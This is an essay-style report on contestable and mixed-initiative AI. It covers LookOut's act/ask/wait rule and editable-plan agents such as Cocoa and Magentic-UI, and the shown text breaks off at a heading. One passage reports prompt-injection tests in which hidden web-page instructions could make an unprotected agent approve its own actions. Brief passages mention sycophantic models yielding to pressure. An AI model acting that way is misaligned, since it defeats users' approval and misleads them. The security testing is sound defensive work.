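# Contestable and mixed-initiative AI: designs that let people negotiate how a system behaves

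## What it means to negotiate with an AI system

Contestable and mixed-initiative AI systems let people question and change how the systems behave during use, and in some cases before use begins. Besides the off switch and settings that most software offers, they may let a person edit a plan before the system carries it out, refuse a single step, ask for the reasons behind a decision and dispute them, or help write the rules for later decisions. The two names come from separate lines of research. Contestability developed among lawyers and designers who worried about people subject to automated decisions. Mixed-initiative interaction is an older idea, which interface researchers took up in the 1990s as they debated how much users should delegate to software.

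Suppose someone tells a calendar assistant, "I'm travelling on Thursday, clear my meetings." The assistant starts moving all six to Friday, including a phone call the person meant to take on the train. The person could press stop, but that would leave the calendar half rearranged. They could drag the call back to Thursday, which would correct the result but not the assistant's interpretation of "travelling". They could dispute the reasoning by asking why the call moved, learning that the assistant treats all travel as time away from the phone, and replying that trains have reception. Or they could change the rule so that phone calls stay where they are on future trips.

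One of these acts can easily happen without the others. An assistant can accept the point about trains, apologize, and still move the call again four weeks later, because the exchange didn't change the information it uses next time. The assistant can also answer the objection with a good reason. If the line runs through tunnels for most of the hour in question, moving the call was sensible, and the person may drop the objection. "Negotiation" is a fair word for designs that allow this kind of exchange, but an exaggeration for a stop button.

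### Contestability

A system is contestable if people can dispute what it does and get a response that can change the outcome. A complaints form that nobody reads is not enough, because it lets people object without getting a response.

*Designing Contestability* (2017), by Tad Hirsch and colleagues, describes an early case, a tool that scored counselling sessions to evaluate how well psychotherapists delivered therapy. According to Lyons, Velloso and Miller's *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), Hirsch's group feared that someone might use the scores "as a blunt assessment tool", and wanted therapists to be able to correct errors and record their disagreement. The group proposed four measures: test the model to make it more accurate; make its output legible, with explanations, confidence scores and a way to trace each result; train the users; and keep monitoring the system for systemic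 faults. A therapist with a grievance would mostly notice the legibility, while the other measures make grievances rarer or better informed.

Two years later, Almada (2019) proposed "contestability by design" in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*. Modern data protection laws already gave people a right to human intervention in automated decisions, but Almada found it unclear whether this right covered only decisions with no human involvement or every decision that automated processing effectively shapes. Almada also saw that people might lack the information to use the right, and that the human who intervened might bring biases of their own. Almada therefore proposed making the means of contesting decisions a requirement at each stage of a system's life, starting with the first design choices. Kars Alfrink and colleagues later developed this approach into a design framework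 that runs from the business case to monitoring.

In a passage quoted in *Designing for Contestation* (2021), Almada says that, at a minimum, users and third parties should be able to "effectively seek human intervention" in a given decision. Sarra (2020) objected in *Put Dialectics into the Machine* that contesting a decision cannot be reduced to calling in a human or to a general protest against the result. This objection seems right, because a reviewer can intervene by reading the file and confirming the score without giving the person concerned a chance to argue.

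Much of this tradition sought remedies outside the AI system. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government on its proposed AI ethics framework, from companies, universities, public bodies and individuals. Most called for the procedures that already exist for human decisions: internal review, then an ombudsman, tribunal or court. Only a couple discussed how someone might contest a decision within the AI system. The sample leans towards academia and business, so it provides little evidence of what the people most exposed to such decisions would want.

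### Mixed-initiative interaction

In mixed-initiative interaction, either the person or the system may take the next step, ask a question or hand over control. Jiang and Arkin (2015) note that researchers have not settled on one definition. The definitions they cite include James Allen's, "a flexible interaction strategy" meant to let the parties work most effectively as a team.

The idea goes back to Jaime Carbonell's SCHOLAR (1970), a teaching program in which student and computer could each ask questions. Interface designers returned to it after a dispute between Ben Shneiderman and Maes. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) presents their debate, which they held before two conference audiences. Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, in which people edit, drag or delete things on screen themselves instead of asking the system to do it. He had coined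 the term in 1982 for systems with rapid, reversible actions and immediate feedback, which at the time of the debate meant updates within a tenth of a second. One demonstration plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days until officials decided on a treatment plan. The officials' own limit was 25 days, and many more cases than expected were far above it. The plot also showed yellow lines that the team first took for a bug, but these were groups of young people whom police had brought in on the same day, in one county, on the same drug charge. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate patterns like that, which people can see at once.

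Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, argued for software agents, programs that learn a user's habits, keep running on their own and act without waiting for a command. Maes reasoned that computer networks had become too large and changeable to lay out on a screen, that most users had no training, and that people with too much to do delegate. One of the lab's agents, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods. Its owner might tell it to ask $12 for a compact disc, accept no less than $9, take up to two months and keep the price high until near the end of that time. It then haggled with other people's agents. Maes granted that using an agent meant giving up some control, and compared it to leaving a car with a mechanic.

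Maes and Shneiderman agreed more than their billing as opponents suggested. Maes called agents and direct manipulation complementary, and said that users must be able to bypass the agent and "must never feel out of control". Shneiderman conceded "half a point": he welcomed adaptive software below the surface as long as what the user saw stayed predictable. They still disagreed partly because they had different problems in mind. Shneiderman was thinking mostly of professionals with orderly data. Maes had picked tasks where mistakes did little harm, such as suggesting a web page, because it would be very hard to build agents that always did the right thing. Her defence therefore doesn't cover agents that delete files or send money.

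They also disagreed about blame. Shneiderman thought that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents undermined human responsibility. Maes saw no special problem and thought people should answer for their agents, as for any software running on their behalf. The printed version describes how a colleague photographed the event with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, which focused on the poster behind the speakers in nearly every picture. Shneiderman divided the blame between himself, for giving no instructions, the colleague who pointed the camera, and perhaps the manufacturer.

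*Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction* (Horvitz, 1999) described the two camps and proposed combining them. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out principles for doing so, using a calendar assistant named LookOut. This approach is based on teamwork, and *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (Horvitz, 2007) identifies the central difficulty as reaching a common understanding of "joint activity", the behaviour of people who work together towards a mutual goal.

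### Why language models bring the two together

A large language model, or "model" for short, is a system, trained on text, that answers and acts on instructions in ordinary language. An AI agent now means a model that carries out tasks in several steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. In 1997 Shneiderman wrote that interaction in natural language had not been a success, and listed the commercial products that had disappeared. That was fair then but is no longer true. Shneiderman's complaint about planning software has held up better. Designers would deliver a system, the first users would ask to change its parameters, and the designers would answer that they had not put that in the interface.

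A user can at least ask a model to behave differently. In the same text box, they can make requests, correct the model, demand reasons and set new rules, including rules that no designer built a control for. Untrained users, who were Maes's concern, can do all of this. But unlike a slider, a written instruction doesn't show the range of possible settings or the current one, so the user may not know whether "be more careful with my calendar" changed anything.

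*MIND (Mixed-Initiative Next-gen Design)* (Dinakar, Lieberman and Wu, 2025) argues that better algorithms alone will not fix unpredictable output, lack of transparency or difficulty in customising, and that models need interfaces that combine agents with direct manipulation. *From Human-Human Collaboration to Human-Agent Collaboration* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that designers treat agents as remote colleagues who coordinate on their own initiative and negotiate over who does what. It also lists everyday failures, such as coding assistants that conflict with edits a person is still making, and acknowledges that agents lack social accountability. Both papers are proposals for workshops that set out research directions and report no measurements.

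People can also use the same text box to begin contesting a system's decision, which once required an outside procedure. Someone who disputed a credit score, for example, had to write to the bank because the scoring formula could not process an argument. A language model can respond to such an objection with a relevant answer and sometimes a different result.

The two traditions start from different assumptions, which is easy to miss because both use the vocabulary of dialogue. Horvitz assumes that the partners want the same thing. The submissions that Lyons and colleagues read focus on unequal power, which opaque systems make worse because the decision-maker has information that the other person cannot see. A bank and an applicant it has rejected, for example, are not engaged in joint activity, and a friendly conversation between them settles little unless someone has the authority to reverse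 the refusal.

### Who is affected, and what reasons they need

The user is the person who operates the system. A decision subject is a person about whom the system decides, and who may never operate it. Hirsch's therapists were both, but more often the roles fall to different people. *Shaping Our Tools* (Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli, 2019) develops its account of contestability around professionals who use software to support expert judgement. A loan officer with such a tool may be able to question every figure it shows, but this doesn't give the applicant the same ability. The calendar assistant also has decision subjects, since it fills the Friday of the user's colleagues.

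People who want to dispute a decision also need the right kind of reason. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, separate explanations, which describe how a decision came about, from justifications, which give reasons meant to make it acceptable. Their worked example is a model that estimates how likely a borrower is to default, with a lender who refuses anyone above a set threshold. The applicant has an income of 900, a stable job and two recent defaults. A standard method, SHAP, splits the score into the model's average output plus a contribution from each fact about the person:

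0.4 (average) + 0.2 (income) + 0.3 (recent defaults) − 0.1 (stable job) = 0.8

That is over the threshold, so the lender refuses the loan. The sum fully explains how the lender reached this decision, and the applicant can check it for mistakes, such as a default recorded through a clerical error. But it does not justify the weight given to low income, the choice of threshold, or the use of this method at all. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) also call for justification in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, arguing that people need a decision's rationale to contest it and that transparency alone does not provide one.

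Explanations can also mislead. When a model is too complex to interpret directly, a common technique varies the applicant's details slightly, records how the score changes and fits a simple formula to the results. Tajouri and colleagues point out that the resulting explanation describes the formula for cases close to one applicant, and not necessarily the model's overall logic. An applicant could therefore successfully dispute the formula without changing the model. A language model's explanation of its own actions can mislead too, since it is also generated text and may not match the process that produced those actions.

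Computer scientists also speak of "recourse", meaning a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs they control, such as savings or debts. Lyons and colleagues treat contestability as the broader idea. Telling someone to earn more and reapply assumes that the decision was correct, while contesting it leaves open whether it was.

### Five questions to ask of any design

The submissions in Australia left four policy decisions open: what people can contest, who may contest it, who is accountable, and what kind of review follows. This report also considers time, and covers systems that people work alongside as well as systems that judge them, so it asks five questions: what is open to change, when it can be changed, who may act, who has the final say, and how long a change lasts.

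People may negotiate over a single result, a plan, the system's interpretation of a request, the data or the rule itself. The Australian government had proposed that people should be able to challenge the "use or output of the algorithm". Many respondents thought this was too narrow and wanted to include training data, decision rules and the role of human staff, though several admitted that an individual would struggle to contest the design of a system they could not inspect.

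The timing matters because some acts cannot be undone. Before the system acts, the person and agent can draft and revise a plan together (co-planning). During the work, both can carry out or correct steps of that plan (co-execution). The agent can also ask the user to allow or refuse a single action (a permission prompt). Afterwards, a person can ask someone to review the decision and possibly reverse it (an appeal). In Kasbah, as Maes described it, owners had nearly all of their influence at the start, through the prices and deadline they set.

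The user and the decision subject are the obvious candidates for the right to act. Some submitters wanted group actions, because a system tends to affect people as members of a group, and some wanted lawyers or public bodies to be able to act on a person's behalf. The Victorian Information Commissioner's office wanted to extend the right to people whom an algorithm might affect in future.

The final say may lie with the user, the model, the company that runs it, or a court. One submission claimed that everyone has a right to a final determination by a person. National Australia Bank warned that a person who remakes a decision may introduce bias, and that the new decision may be hard to reproduce. Models raise this question in a new form because they can be sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with the user or give way to pressure whether or not the user is right. A sycophantic model scores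 well in user ratings and tests of steerability, which is how easily a user can get a system to change direction. But if any objection will move the model, the user learns nothing from its agreement and can't rely on it to point out what they have missed.

How long a change lasts is the easiest of the five to overlook. Dragging the phone call back to Thursday fixes one entry. An instruction in the conversation may last until the conversation ends, a saved preference until someone deletes it, and a change to the model's training, which affects every user, until the next version. Longer is not always better, because permission that a user gave in a hurry can last as long as a rule they considered carefully. A calendar that leaves every train call in place will do so even when the train is full and the call is confidential.

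## LookOut: a calendar assistant that decides when to act, ask or wait

Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft Research built LookOut in the late 1990s as an add-on to Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. Each time the user opened an email, LookOut estimated how likely the user was to want to schedule something. It then drafted an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing. Researchers still use its method of choosing among these three options, now for language models that must decide whether to interrupt someone with a question.

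### From an email to a draft appointment

LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that a user reading an email would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. Horvitz reports that the team first trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If the probability was high enough, LookOut searched the text for a date and time. It interpreted relative dates from the day the sender wrote the message, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's email meant today, and it assigned typical hours to phrases such as "grab lunch". It then filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save. If it couldn't find a specific time, it opened the calendar at the most likely day, week or month and left the rest to the user.

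Users could choose whether LookOut made these offers through ordinary windows and dialog boxes or through an animated character that spoke and listened. They could accept an offer by saying "sure" or "do it" and dismiss it by saying "nah" or "go away". If they said nothing, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, but it waited longer if they said "hmm". Users could also turn off automatic offers and start LookOut only by clicking its icon.

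### The twelve principles

Five of the twelve principles that Horvitz published with LookOut concern when the system should step in. Automation should do something clearly better than the user could do by hand. The system should allow for its uncertainty about the user's goals, consider the user's attention when timing an offer, and weigh the expected benefits and drawbacks before acting. It should ask the user a question when the answer would settle an important doubt, allowing for the chance that the question will be a nuisance.

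Four more principles limit the damage from wrong guesses. Users should be able to start or stop the service quickly, and to turn down an offer easily or let it lapse. The system should attempt less when it is less sure, as LookOut did when it opened a whole week instead of guessing an hour. It should also let users finish or correct its work. The last three principles concern working together over time. The system should be polite, remember recent exchanges so that the user can refer back to them, and keep learning from what the user does.

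Most of the twelve principles are about making a system that people will seldom need to overrule. Users get their power mainly from the principles on starting, stopping and correcting it. None of the twelve requires the system to give reasons, so a LookOut user could reject a draft appointment but had no way to dispute how the system had classified the email.

### Deriving the rule

Let p be the probability that the user wants to schedule something. Each option has one value (a "utility") if the user does want this and another if not. The expected utility of an option is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

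expected utility = p × (value if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value if not wanted)

LookOut chose the option with the highest expected utility. Take acting and waiting first. Let B be what the user gains when LookOut acts on a real wish instead of waiting, and C what the user loses when it acts without one. Acting is better when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

and the two options are equally good at p = C / (C + B). The more an unwanted action costs, the surer the system must be before it acts.

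The third option is to ask. An unneeded question usually bothers the user less than an unneeded action, but if the user does want the appointment, asking first is slower than just making it. Asking therefore tends to be best when the probability that the user wants the appointment is neither high nor low. The values below are illustrative and do not come from Horvitz.

| | User wants to schedule | User does not |
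|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 1 |

With these values, acting has an expected utility of p, asking 0.7 + 0.1p, and waiting 1 − 0.7p. Waiting and asking are equal at p = 0.375, and asking and acting are equal at about p = 0.78. LookOut would therefore wait when p is below 0.375, ask when it is between 0.375 and 0.78, and act when it is above 0.78. For an email with p = 0.6, asking has an expected utility of 0.76, compared with 0.60 for acting and 0.58 for waiting.

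Now suppose an unwanted appointment has a value of −0.5 instead of 0, perhaps because it sends out invitations. The upper threshold rises to about 0.86, but the lower one stays the same because it depends only on the values of waiting and asking. Horvitz expected the values to shift with circumstances. An unwanted window is more disruptive when the user is deep in other work, and less disruptive on a large screen, where it covers less. A missed chance to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, so the system should act at a lower probability.

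The values are therefore open to negotiation. Two people could agree that p is 0.8 for the same email and reasonably want different things. With the first set of values LookOut acts, and with the second it asks. Users could enter their own utilities, which LookOut used to calculate new thresholds, or set the two thresholds directly. They could thus change the rule before it produced a bad result, without any input from the software. Senders and other guests had no say, although an invitation sent by mistake would land in their inboxes too.

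### Timing, learning and the evidence

A good offer can still come too early, while the user is reading. To find a better moment, Horvitz's team recorded how long several users spent on a message before they opened the scheduling service themselves. The time rose with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve. LookOut used this data to set its default delay, but it could also fit a curve to an individual's habits or wait a fixed time that the user chose.

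LookOut kept learning during use. If the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stored that message as relevant to scheduling, and it retrained its classifier on a timetable the user could set. This improved its estimate of p and its timing. The utilities changed only if the user changed them, so even if someone dismissed the character every morning, LookOut did not lower the utility it assigned to interrupting.

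There is little evidence that LookOut's design helped people. Horvitz gives the timing data and explains how LookOut saves steps even when it guesses wrong, by leaving the user near the right page of the calendar. But the paper reports no error rate for the classifier and no trial comparing people with and without LookOut. The derivation shows what a system should do given correct probabilities and values, but it doesn't show whether LookOut had either.

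### What Microsoft shipped instead

LookOut's better-known relative is the Office Assistant, whose paperclip character, Clippy, appeared in Office 97. The Office Assistant descended from Lumière, a project that Horvitz and colleagues began in 1993 to infer from people's actions what help they needed with software. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes an early experiment in which people worked on spreadsheet tasks while experts in another room watched their screens and typed advice. The participants thought the advice came from an experimental help system. Even when it was wrong, they often took it seriously and tried the features it mentioned. The experts saw this as a sign that they had guessed correctly and sent more advice like it. With practice, the experts became more cautious and broke their advice into small steps.

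The Lumière prototype for Excel offered unrequested help only when the estimated probability that the user needed it passed a threshold. The offer came with a slider for adjusting that threshold, which the team called a "volume control". Microsoft left this way of offering unrequested help out of Office 97, which used the probabilistic models only when users asked for help. Simpler rules decided when Clippy, the assistant character, would pop up with tips. The researchers had worried that this would distract people, according to Horvitz's web page *Lumiere Project*. In April 2001, Microsoft announced that Office XP would come with Clippy turned off, saying the new version was so easy to use that nobody needed Clippy (Microsoft, 2001).

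Clippy's demotion provides little evidence for or against the rule behind LookOut, because Clippy did not use the rule and Office 97 included no version with the slider for comparison.

### Shared understanding, and Contextify

LookOut handled uncertainty about a single yes-or-no matter. In 2007, Horvitz called for a common understanding that also covers the goal of a shared task and who does which part of it. People maintain this understanding with nods and puzzled looks. As an example of its breakdown, Horvitz gave the 1977 Tenerife air disaster, in which 583 people died. He imagined software with a coloured glow that would turn from green to yellow to red as the software's understanding got worse.

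In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues apply this to agents built on language models. They point out that users need to be able to check how the agent interpreted their goal, as well as state it. For instance, an agent asked to fix a bug might miss the requirement that the fix work with older versions of the program.

Much of the shared understanding with a language model is in the context, the text the model works from when it writes its next reply. In an ordinary chat this is mostly the conversation so far, including abandoned ideas and mistakes. Users can tell the model to ignore something, but can't easily see whether it has. *Mixed-Initiative Context* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Contextify, a system that lets people edit the context directly. It shows a chat beside a map in which each message is a node. The user can exclude a message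 without deleting it, rewrite it, or start a branch whose contents stay out of the main conversation. If the model has invented a skill while polishing someone's CV, the user can delete the claim from the model's reply so that later interview practice doesn't build on it.

The model may also suggest starting a new branch when the subject changes, returning to the main thread when a side question seems settled, or saving a way of working for reuse. Nothing happens until the user approves, and the system adapts later suggestions based on which ones the user accepts or refuses. LookOut's eleventh principle was that the system should keep a memory that both it and the user could refer to. In Contextify, both can also reorganise that memory.

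Li and colleagues tested Contextify with six people, who each spent 15 minutes designing a product with it and 15 minutes designing another with ChatGPT. In interviews, participants' sense of control came mainly from seeing what was in the context, more than from being able to change it. One said, "I can tell which information is inside the context window and which is not." Three of the six would rather have left the organising to the AI. Some said they wouldn't have thought to branch without a prompt, but one who welcomed suggestions while brainstorming didn't want them once the direction was set, when an interruption had, in Horvitz's terms, a higher cost.

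Participants also found the choice between accepting and rejecting suggestions too narrow. One wanted to put a suggestion in another branch and leave it for now. Another feared ending up with an "empty head" after clicking accept all day. Contextify scored 72.08 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, but the study has no such score for ChatGPT to compare it with. The study is good evidence about what six people noticed and wanted, but it did not measure whether the designs were any better. Even with a map, users can control which text goes into the context but can't see which parts of it the model draws on.

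### When should a model ask?

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) returns to Horvitz's original choice, replacing the fixed value of asking with a calculation. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, it considers the possible answers, revises the probabilities, and works out how much better its final choice would be on average. It asks only if this gain exceeds a penalty for asking. A question whose answer would not change the choice therefore has no value, however uncertain the model is. Across four tasks, including medical diagnosis and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. The researchers set the values of outcomes themselves, making a correct diagnosis worth 10, for example, and a correct guess of an animal worth 1.

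The method did less well in *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. The researchers measured the burden on users by counting one unit of attention for each question, and up to two more if it was hard to read or not worth asking. An adapted version of the value-of-information rule did not reduce this burden, and telling models to ask sparingly reduced it by only 16%. Hard limits of one, two and three questions reduced it by 73%, 52% and 36%.

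The models kept 86% to 94% of their task score under these limits, but they could earn much of that score without asking anything. They kept 49%, 71% and 80% of the gain that came from asking. The quality of the questions also varied widely. On telephone-support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9, so a limit that suits one model would keep the other from making full use of its abilities.

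Requiring an agent to ask questions does not solve the problem either. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for different kinds of user, forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question per task. Task completion did not clearly improve, and the agent took more steps.

Timing has changed more than anything else since LookOut. LookOut could let the user finish reading because it had not started work, but an agent in the middle of a long task keeps building on its assumptions while it waits to ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this delay by leaving a detail out of an agent's instructions and supplying it later. On one set of tasks, agents succeeded at least once in three tries 80% of the time with full instructions, and 40% of the time when they never properly learned the goal. Supplying the missing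 goal a tenth of the way through raised success to 78%. Supplying it three tenths of the way through raised success to only 50%, and by seven tenths it no longer helped. Missing details about which data to use stayed useful until about halfway.

By default, the models in that study timed their questions badly. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of sessions, with the first coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, with the first coming 50% of the way through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have replaced all three, so these percentages may not describe current systems. But the reason for asking about goals early does not depend on the model.

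### Who knows what an interruption costs?

All these rules need numbers that nobody has, so LookOut started from defaults, and Dong and colleagues chose their own values. Zhang and colleagues state that how much a demand on attention burdens a user varies from person to person, and that a system cannot know this in advance. Few people could say whether an unwanted appointment is worth 0 or −0.5 to them. In a group, there may not be a single right answer. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), a test of AI in group chats, uses the participants' own judgements of when it should speak, and treats their lasting disagreements as real differences instead of errors.

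The objection is correct, but it matters less than it seems to. In the worked example, the change from 0 to −0.5 affected only emails with a probability between 0.78 and 0.86. For all other emails, a rough value gives the right behaviour, provided that the probabilities are sound. Researchers can also report the value at which the better choice changes and let users decide what value to assign. Zhang and colleagues, for example, report that someone who would give up more than about two points of task score, out of 100, to avoid one unit of attention cost is better off with a three-question limit than with no limit.

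Horvitz's framework also lets an unsure system ask, which works when the uncertainty is about what the user wants now. But the system still needs values, because asking burdens the user, and the size of that burden is one of the unknown numbers. If both values of asking in the example were 0.18 lower, asking would not be the best option at any probability. A system could ask about the burden itself ("Should I check with you before making appointments?"), which is reasonable if one answer covers many later emails, but it still has to guess whether that question is welcome.

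In practice, someone has to pick a starting value and let the user adjust it. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to take as input a penalty for asking a question and a penalty for each word of its answer. The model asked when the penalty for questions was low and guessed when both penalties were high. It also adapted to penalties it had not seen in training, whereas models that were only given the penalties in their instructions did not adjust. The team left finding the right penalty for each person to future research.

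Users who set the threshold for offers by hand also have a problem, because interruptions are easier to notice than missed offers. As a modest remedy, LookOut could show a red check mark on its icon when automatic offers were switched off and it would otherwise have offered help. Hovering over the icon showed what it would have done. Checking that mark for a week would probably teach users more about where to set the threshold than trying to put a number on their annoyance.

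## Cocoa and Magentic-UI: plans that people and agents edit together

LookOut made one decision for each email, but an agent that reviews a field of research or books travel makes dozens in a row. Asking the user about each would take longer than doing the job by hand. Co-planning takes less time because the user can correct the agent's whole list of steps at once. Cocoa, from the Allen Institute for AI and three universities, and Magentic-UI, from Microsoft Research, both combine co-planning with co-execution once the work is under way.

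### A research question in Cocoa

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent inside a document editor for scientists. The researchers first interviewed nine doctoral students, who wanted help finding and understanding papers but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning themselves. One doubted that the tinkering should be automated, since "the process is as helpful as the final result".

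The paper follows a fictional researcher, Nora, whose project notes include the question "What are new ways AI agents can interactively elicit human feedback?" She highlights it and calls the agent, which reads the rest of the document for context and offers several plans. The one she picks appears in her notes as a bulleted list, which she edits like any other. She changes one step so that the agent looks up prominent authors first, deletes a summary she doesn't need and adds a step at the end. An edit like the first can make later steps incoherent, because a search meant to start from a list of papers now receives a list of authors. Cocoa detects this and rewrites the steps that follow.

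Each step also has a switch that assigns it to the agent or the user. Nora gives the agent the paper searches, which are laborious and do little harm if they go wrong. She keeps the step of choosing the first few papers, which the agent will use as the starting point for a wider search. When she clicks "Run all", the agent completes the first step and stops at the second, which is hers. In a side panel she looks over the topics it has found and adds some papers that a collaborator once recommended. The agent continues from her list. When a later search returns papers she considers irrelevant, she deletes them, and the remaining steps use the corrected list. She can reword a step that has already run and run it again, and Cocoa then redoes every step after it. Towards the end she finds the agent's account of common themes unsatisfying, so she assigns that step to herself and reads the papers.

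The design comes from computational notebooks, in which data scientists run a program one block at a time and look at each result before going on. Its main advantage over a chat is that users can easily see where to make a correction. Someone who dislikes the third of six results can change the third step, whereas in a chat they have to describe the change and hope the agent leaves the first two steps alone.

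### A shuttle booking in Magentic-UI

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that browses the web, writes code and handles files. In the paper's example, an employee needs a shuttle to work the next day. If the request is unclear, the agent asks a question. It then shows a plan, and the employee corrects the booking link and the pick-up point by editing the steps or typing a message. The agent does not start until the employee accepts the plan.

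While the agent works, the employee can see its browser next to the list of steps. They decide they want a different seat and click on it, which gives them control at once, and then let the agent carry on. The agent asks them to enter payment details and approve the booking. Afterwards they can save the procedure as a plan. A model writes the plan from the record of the whole task, including what the employee typed, and the employee can edit it. Next week's booking can then start from the right link and pick-up point, so corrections can last as long as the employee keeps the plan.

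In Magentic-UI, a coordinating program called the Orchestrator assigns work to several specialised agents and treats the user as another member of the team. It works from a written description of the user, which lists solving CAPTCHAs as something they can do and includes an instruction to try the other agents before asking the user for help. The developers settled on this wording through informal use because they had no data on when to interrupt the user. LookOut's designers had the same problem when setting a number for the value of asking, where Magentic-UI uses written instructions.

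Requests for approval follow a different rule. The developers label each type of action by whether it can be undone. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button might need it, so a second model judges each case.

The team staged 24 attacks on the system, such as web pages containing hidden instructions for the agent, and none worked against the normal configuration. When they switched the protections off, hidden instructions could make the agent log in to its own web interface and approve its own actions. The user therefore has the final say only if the system has an approval step and the agent cannot operate it.

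Nora decides in advance which steps are hers, and Cocoa always stops at them. The employee using Magentic-UI can step in at any time, but unless they are watching, they depend on the Orchestrator to detect that it is stuck.

### Sixteen researchers and a chat window

Feng and colleagues compared Cocoa with a chat window that used the same GPT-4o agent and the same tools for searching millions of papers. Sixteen researchers in or near computer science brought unfinished questions from their own projects and worked on one with each system for about 25 minutes. Participants rated both systems on a five-point scale, and the first author coded the recordings for how they spent their time.

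| | Chat | Cocoa |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to steer (median rating) | 3 | 4 |
| Easy to use (median rating) | 4.5 | 4 |
| Useful (median rating) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Time inspecting output | 54.1% | 33.6% |
| Time correcting output or doing own steps | 3.1% | 15.2% |
| Time planning | 17.4% | 21.5% |

The differences in steerability, inspection and correction were statistically significant, but the other three differences were not. No participant rated Cocoa as harder to steer than the chat. People who could directly change the results did so, and spent much less of the session only reading the agent's output.

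They did not find the results more useful, though. They felt more in control and behaved more actively, and did not find Cocoa clearly harder to use, but the study gives no evidence that their research questions got better answers. The ratings may also be slightly biased toward Cocoa, since the first author ran every session and participants could probably guess which system was new. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that, because the chat had no editable plan, the comparison can't separate the effect of the plan from that of running it step by step or correcting results in a side panel.

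Participants completed 86 steps. They edited 28 (32.6%, misprinted as 36.5% in the paper's table) and reassigned 15. They also added 12 steps and deleted four. The agent's searches and lists produced about 13 items per step, of which people deleted two on average. So they left most of the agent's proposals unchanged, which could mean that the proposals were good or that nobody looked closely.

Most participants gave the agent every step, reassigning even the high-level ones that Cocoa had assigned to them by default. One was curious to see "how the bot does it", and another said there was no time in the session to do steps themselves.

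### What people kept for themselves over a week

Seven of the sixteen then used Cocoa for a week on a project of their own, and they kept more steps for themselves than before. These included making strategic decisions, writing and developing arguments, running experiments and evaluations, reading papers closely, and working out the core idea and what was new about it. One usually kept the last step because they didn't trust the agent with the project's main innovation, which nobody had tried before. Another had the agent look up the key literature, added material from their own interview notes, and then had the agent propose interventions based on both. The same person said they would have given the agent more steps if they had only been exploring a topic.

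These seven volunteered for a second round, so they probably liked Cocoa more than the other nine did, and the evidence is mostly what they said in interviews. The change is still informative because the same people had behaved so differently before. Researchers can hand over a step in a laboratory session just to see what happens, but in a real project they have to defend the result and may want the practice of doing the work themselves.

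Over the week, participants also raised complaints that could not have come up in 25 minutes. When Cocoa replanned, it replaced the old steps, which some participants had wanted to keep for reference. Several couldn't tell which parts of the document or of earlier plans the agent was drawing on. The testers of Contextify, the editable map of a chat, had valued this kind of visibility.

### Simulated users who knew the answer

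Mozannar and colleagues measured accuracy, but they used models to simulate the user. They tested Magentic-UI on 162 validation questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions each have one short correct answer and may require browsing, reading files or running code. Running on GPT-4o, Magentic-UI solved 30.3% of them on its own.

The team then added two kinds of simulated user, neither of which had any tools. One ran on o4-mini, a stronger model than the agent's own, and raised the score to 42.6%. The other ran on GPT-4o, as the agent did, but had extra information about each question, including a human-written solution plan, and raised the score to 51.9%.

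Both simulated users could comment on the plan and help when the agent asked. They also supplied an answer if Magentic-UI finished without one, which would be an odd thing to ask of a real user. The simulated user with side information did this in 18% of tasks, and the written solutions it worked from often contained the correct answer.

The simulated user's own answers could account for much of the agent's 21.6-percentage-point gain over working alone. If those answers were all right, and the agent alone would have failed every one of those questions, they would account for 18 points. The team had also told the simulated user not to give answers away, but it did so in 6% of the tasks that Magentic-UI answered itself. In the most extreme case, the simulated user's own answers and the ones it gave away could together account for the whole gain. The true share is probably smaller, since a model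 without tools will get some answers wrong even with notes. But it's unclear from the headline figures how much of the gain came from better plans and timely hints, which co-planning and co-execution are supposed to provide. The agent asked the simulated user for help in only 10% of tasks, and about once in each.

Mozannar and colleagues regard the result as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real people can step in whenever they like. That would be reasonable if real people were as well informed, but someone who delegates a question rarely has a worked solution to it and may be busy with something else when the agent goes wrong.

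### Twelve people and three tasks at once

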